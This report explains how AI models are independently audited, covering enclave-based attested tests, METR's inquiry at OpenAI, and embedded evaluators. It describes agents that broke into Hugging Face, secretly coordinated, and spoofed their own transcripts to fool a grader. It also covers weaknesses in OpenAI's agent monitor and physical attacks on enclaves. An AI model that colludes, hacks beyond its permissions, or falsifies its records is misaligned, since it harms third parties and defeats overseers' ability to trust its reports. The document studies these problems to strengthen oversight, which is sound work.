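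Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap compared with the hardware the gateway would monitor. A demonstration would show only that the gateway works when nobody attacks it, so governments would also need skilled attackers to try to break it. Independent tests are especially important because Cankaya wrote or co-wrote the overall design, the side-channel study and the paper on the gateway.

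## Attested tests and evaluators inside AI companies

Commercially available cloud servers can produce evidence that lets outsiders check a single test of one AI model, though monitoring a whole data centre is still only a plan. Without such evidence, anyone who reads an evaluator's report has to trust the evaluator about which questions were asked and the developer about which model was tested. Protected hardware can replace part of that trust, but it cannot show how a company reacts when its own staff find something alarming. To make that visible to evaluators, AI companies have begun to let them work inside their offices, on terms that the companies largely set.

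### How an attested test works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps every other program out of it, including the software of the cloud company that runs the machine.

Outsiders also need to know what software is running inside the enclave, which they can learn through remote attestation. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hashes with a private key that no program can extract. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expected.

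Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a test around these two functions. Suppose a developer has a secret model and an evaluator has 500 secret questions. The test then runs as follows:

1. The evaluator agrees with a regulator on the questions and the scoring program. The enclave's basic software is public, so anyone can rebuild it and work out what its hash should be.
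2. The enclave starts, creates a new pair of encryption keys and publishes the public one with an attestation.
3. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model in encrypted form. The evaluator does the same with the questions and the scoring program. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave hashes everything it has received, runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

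The enclave hides the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. Customers can also benefit if the developer later serves the model from another enclave. That enclave loads only a model whose hash matches the one in the log, and it signs each answer, so the developer cannot have a cautious model tested and then sell a less cautious one under the same name.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor and with the kind of graphics chip that normally runs AI models. A token is a word or part of a word.

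| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics chip. The paper lists the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics chip. But its own prices, $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics chip, give a ratio of about 48, and 21.7 fits the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip. Most of the extra cost came from doing without a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave that includes one to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

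The enclave was also short of memory, so the model had to be compressed, and the compression probably explains much of the drop in correct answers. A developer can get a signed statement that a compressed copy came from the original model, but this does not prove that the two behave alike, so a safety test of the copy may miss faults in the original.

### A test of Gemini that Google could not read

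In August 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave with a graphics chip. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the pilot. AVERI, an American institute founded by former OpenAI policy research head Miles Brundage, ran one test with unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second with its own questions.

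The design was meant to keep the questions secret without the non-logging promises that AISI relies on. Each side also had secret code, which was a harder problem because neither wanted to approve a program it could not read. The engineers divided the code into small pieces and let each side hide the sensitive ones. A hidden piece could call only functions on an approved list, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could then accept code it had not read, because that code could not send the questions out.

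The pilot fell short of this design in two ways. Some of Google's code was too difficult to divide up in time, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, so the public learned nothing about Gemini's safety from the pilot.

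Speed was no longer the main obstacle. The pilot's technical report cites Nvidia measurements that put the slowdown below 5%, and it identifies legal agreements and code review as the main expense. But the pilot's model fitted on one chip, and the largest models need many. The technique has advanced quickly since a 2024 trial, which used GPT-2, an obsolete model, and five sample questions.

### What happens when someone opens the server

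In 2025 several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat its enclaves with cheap equipment. They placed a small device between the processor and its memory that could observe or alter the encrypted traffic. In some experiments they recovered the key that signs attestations, which would let someone sign a false statement about any software. Intel and AMD, which made the processors, replied that they do not design these products to withstand attackers with physical access.

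That reply may satisfy a company that rents space in a well-guarded data centre, but it is less reassuring to an evaluator when the developer owns the building, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, which ran on an Intel processor. A developer that wanted the evaluator's questions could send its own technician to the server. Guards and cameras would help, as would putting the server in a building that neither side controls.

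Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. This protects the result much better than it protects the secrets. Suppose each of three kinds of enclave has a 5% chance of being breakable, independently of the others. A cheat must forge all three results, and the chance that all three enclaves are breakable is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. A thief who wants the questions needs only one breakable enclave, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

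### What a signed score leaves open

Even perfect hardware would prove only that a particular program gave a particular model a certain score. If a test's 500 questions were all in English, a model that helps with bomb-making when asked in Welsh could still get a perfect score with a valid signature.

A developer could also test many versions and publish the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. Suppose that 27 versions of a model each have a true failure rate of 3%, and the limit is 2%, or 10 failures in 500 questions. Each version has about an 11.5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

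1 − 0.885²⁷ ≈ 96%.

The remedy is to log every test when it starts, so that abandoned attempts remain visible.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the specific settings tested. Nobody can tell from a score whether managers ignored a warning, or whether a dangerous habit appeared during training and then became hidden. To find out, someone has to read the company's records and talk to its staff.

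### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, then went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

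METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. Although METR could not have kept this as income, the researchers would have got through far less material without it.

OpenAI chose the period the evaluators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The agreement excluded two important issues: whether the company's safeguards worked and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's own report on the incident found that cheating had increased during a training run that helped to produce the main model involved, and that further training had reinforced it. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

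The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems or question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they had to ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300.

They also checked whether that set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. If a host held back transcripts, some messages would have no matching transcript. But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, so this check would not reveal whether it had removed the matching messages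 too. The researchers saw no sign that it had.

The agents were a clearer threat to the evidence than OpenAI was. They wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to fake them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had at some point made the record show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out better ones. A hash commitment cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start, so the agents must not be able to tamper with the program that writes the record. METR has since argued that companies should protect such tools as security-critical infrastructure.

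Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for Wijk and colleagues to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. The analyst model overlooked data and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which made malicious acts seem more innocent. The researchers did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. A competitor's model might have been more detached, but using one would have required OpenAI to let its secrets pass through a rival's servers.

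### The dispute over METR's independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the terms. The researchers' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 exact quotations in public. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without explanation, and they stated that it had not.

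Mother Jones judged the result "not exactly a complete study" because the visit was short and the AI assistants were unreliable. METR (2026) gave another reason for doubt when it disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. A company with that power can suppress a finding by withholding approval, even if it never edits the text.

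Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and argue that OpenAI was forthcoming and set a good precedent. Readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without this worry.

METR's best reply is that it does not need the companies' money. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still needs the companies' permission, and a developer that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next. METR can point to better terms in recent work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it thanked four developers for allowing more editorial independence than before. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, it read the unredacted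 text and assessed whether Anthropic's cuts were justified.

Progress has been uneven, though. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks at OpenAI that summer trying to get past the software that monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and the public a summary. This time the evaluators could not disclose where OpenAI had made cuts, although marking the cuts would not have helped attackers the way publishing the weaknesses in full would have.

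### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The information they cannot see includes customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can demand cuts only in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a cut without revealing the removed material.

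Anthropic withholds its model designs because evaluators may also work for competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. For the same reason, the six evaluators cannot share their work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. This use of least privilege limits what a thief could take from METR's offices, but it also means fewer colleagues can spot a mistake.

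Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has business ties to Anthropic, which pays for its work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business.

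OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, and they give less access than Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI had excluded this kind of question in July. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own safety tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire analyses the models' inner workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

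Critics objected most to the limits on conversation. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with others who approach its team. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can prove it another way, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that the company expects to deepen access, and that assessors can ask to meet other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

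Employees may be reluctant to talk to evaluators in any case. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals give employees who have doubts about a model a reason not to share them with evaluators.

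### How much confidence an audit deserves

Companies may describe both a three-week test and a two-year inspection as independent audits, so readers need a way to tell them apart. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and 47 co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels. These levels describe how far others can rely on an evaluator's conclusion, unlike RUSI's access levels, which describe what the evaluator can see. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

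| Level | Time and access | Cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's internals, internal safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and skilled fraud |
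| 3, high | Several years; all models and the authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring equipment or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks of the hardware itself | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1 the auditor mostly believes what the company says. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that customers get the model that was tested. Level 4 would combine people inside the company with attested hardware and suit a treaty between rival states. In January 2026 the paper described only level 1 as achievable immediately and recommended level 2 as the next goal for leading companies.

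On this scale, METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to have most of the features of level 2, and METR's right to publish goes beyond that level. The arrangement falls short of level 3 because Anthropic can keep some subjects closed. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to level 1 in length, though Transluce sees more internal material than that level requires.

The paper makes its independence rules stricter at each level. Level 1 requires an ordinary conflict-of-interest statement. Level 2 adds waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and bars auditors from depending on one client for their income. At level 3, funding must come from someone other than the audited company. Several authors work for evaluators, which would gain business if companies adopted the scheme, but the rules would also restrict how those evaluators earn their income.

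### What laws and pledges require

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Evaluators can cite it when a developer offers worse terms, but no developer has to accept it.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audits check compliance, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a weak safety plan.

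California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that auditors register with a state agency and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct. Registration could help a developer recognise an impostor, but it would not give a registered auditor access to anything.

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. IT Pro notes that OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November agreements, so the pledge has had some effect. But OpenAI chose its four assessors itself and gave each different terms.

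Rules on auditing cover the auditor's own security in much less detail. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that laws such as SB 315 require security and privacy in audits but include little guidance on how to achieve them. A general duty to keep data safe would not have specified that METR should look for keys on its researchers' private servers. Legislators could require specific measures, such as keys that expire and a deadline for telling the developer about a break-in. But very strict rules would shut out small nonprofits and leave the work to consulting firms that also sell services to developers.

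### Working on the host's premises

Embedding evaluators inside a company protects its secrets well. During the summer exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building, so a burglar at METR's offices would have found little from that project. But the host company could see what evaluators search for on its laptops, and it can cancel their passes. After some months, the evaluators may also come to like the people whose work they are judging.

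Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

A second evaluator would reduce this dependence. If two evaluators work separately and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The benefit disappears if the host gives both the same incomplete set of records, so the second evaluator should make its own requests, take its own samples, and preferably be chosen by someone other than the host. Adding evaluators also gives spies more people to deceive, which is a reason to keep the second team on the premises too.

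Disclosing funding lets readers judge an evaluator's motives but doesn't remove them. Anthropic disclosed that it paid Faculty, but Faculty could still lose Anthropic as a customer. Brundage has suggested a fund that the whole industry pays into, or a rule that companies may pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, although it accepts free use of their models, as METR does.

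The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. It needs a deadline, because a company that cannot veto a report may still delay it until the model is on sale. It also needs a fair way to handle real secrets. The second evaluator could read the full report on site and then state publicly whether the published version represents it fairly. This would take days instead of months, and the confidential pages could stay in the building.
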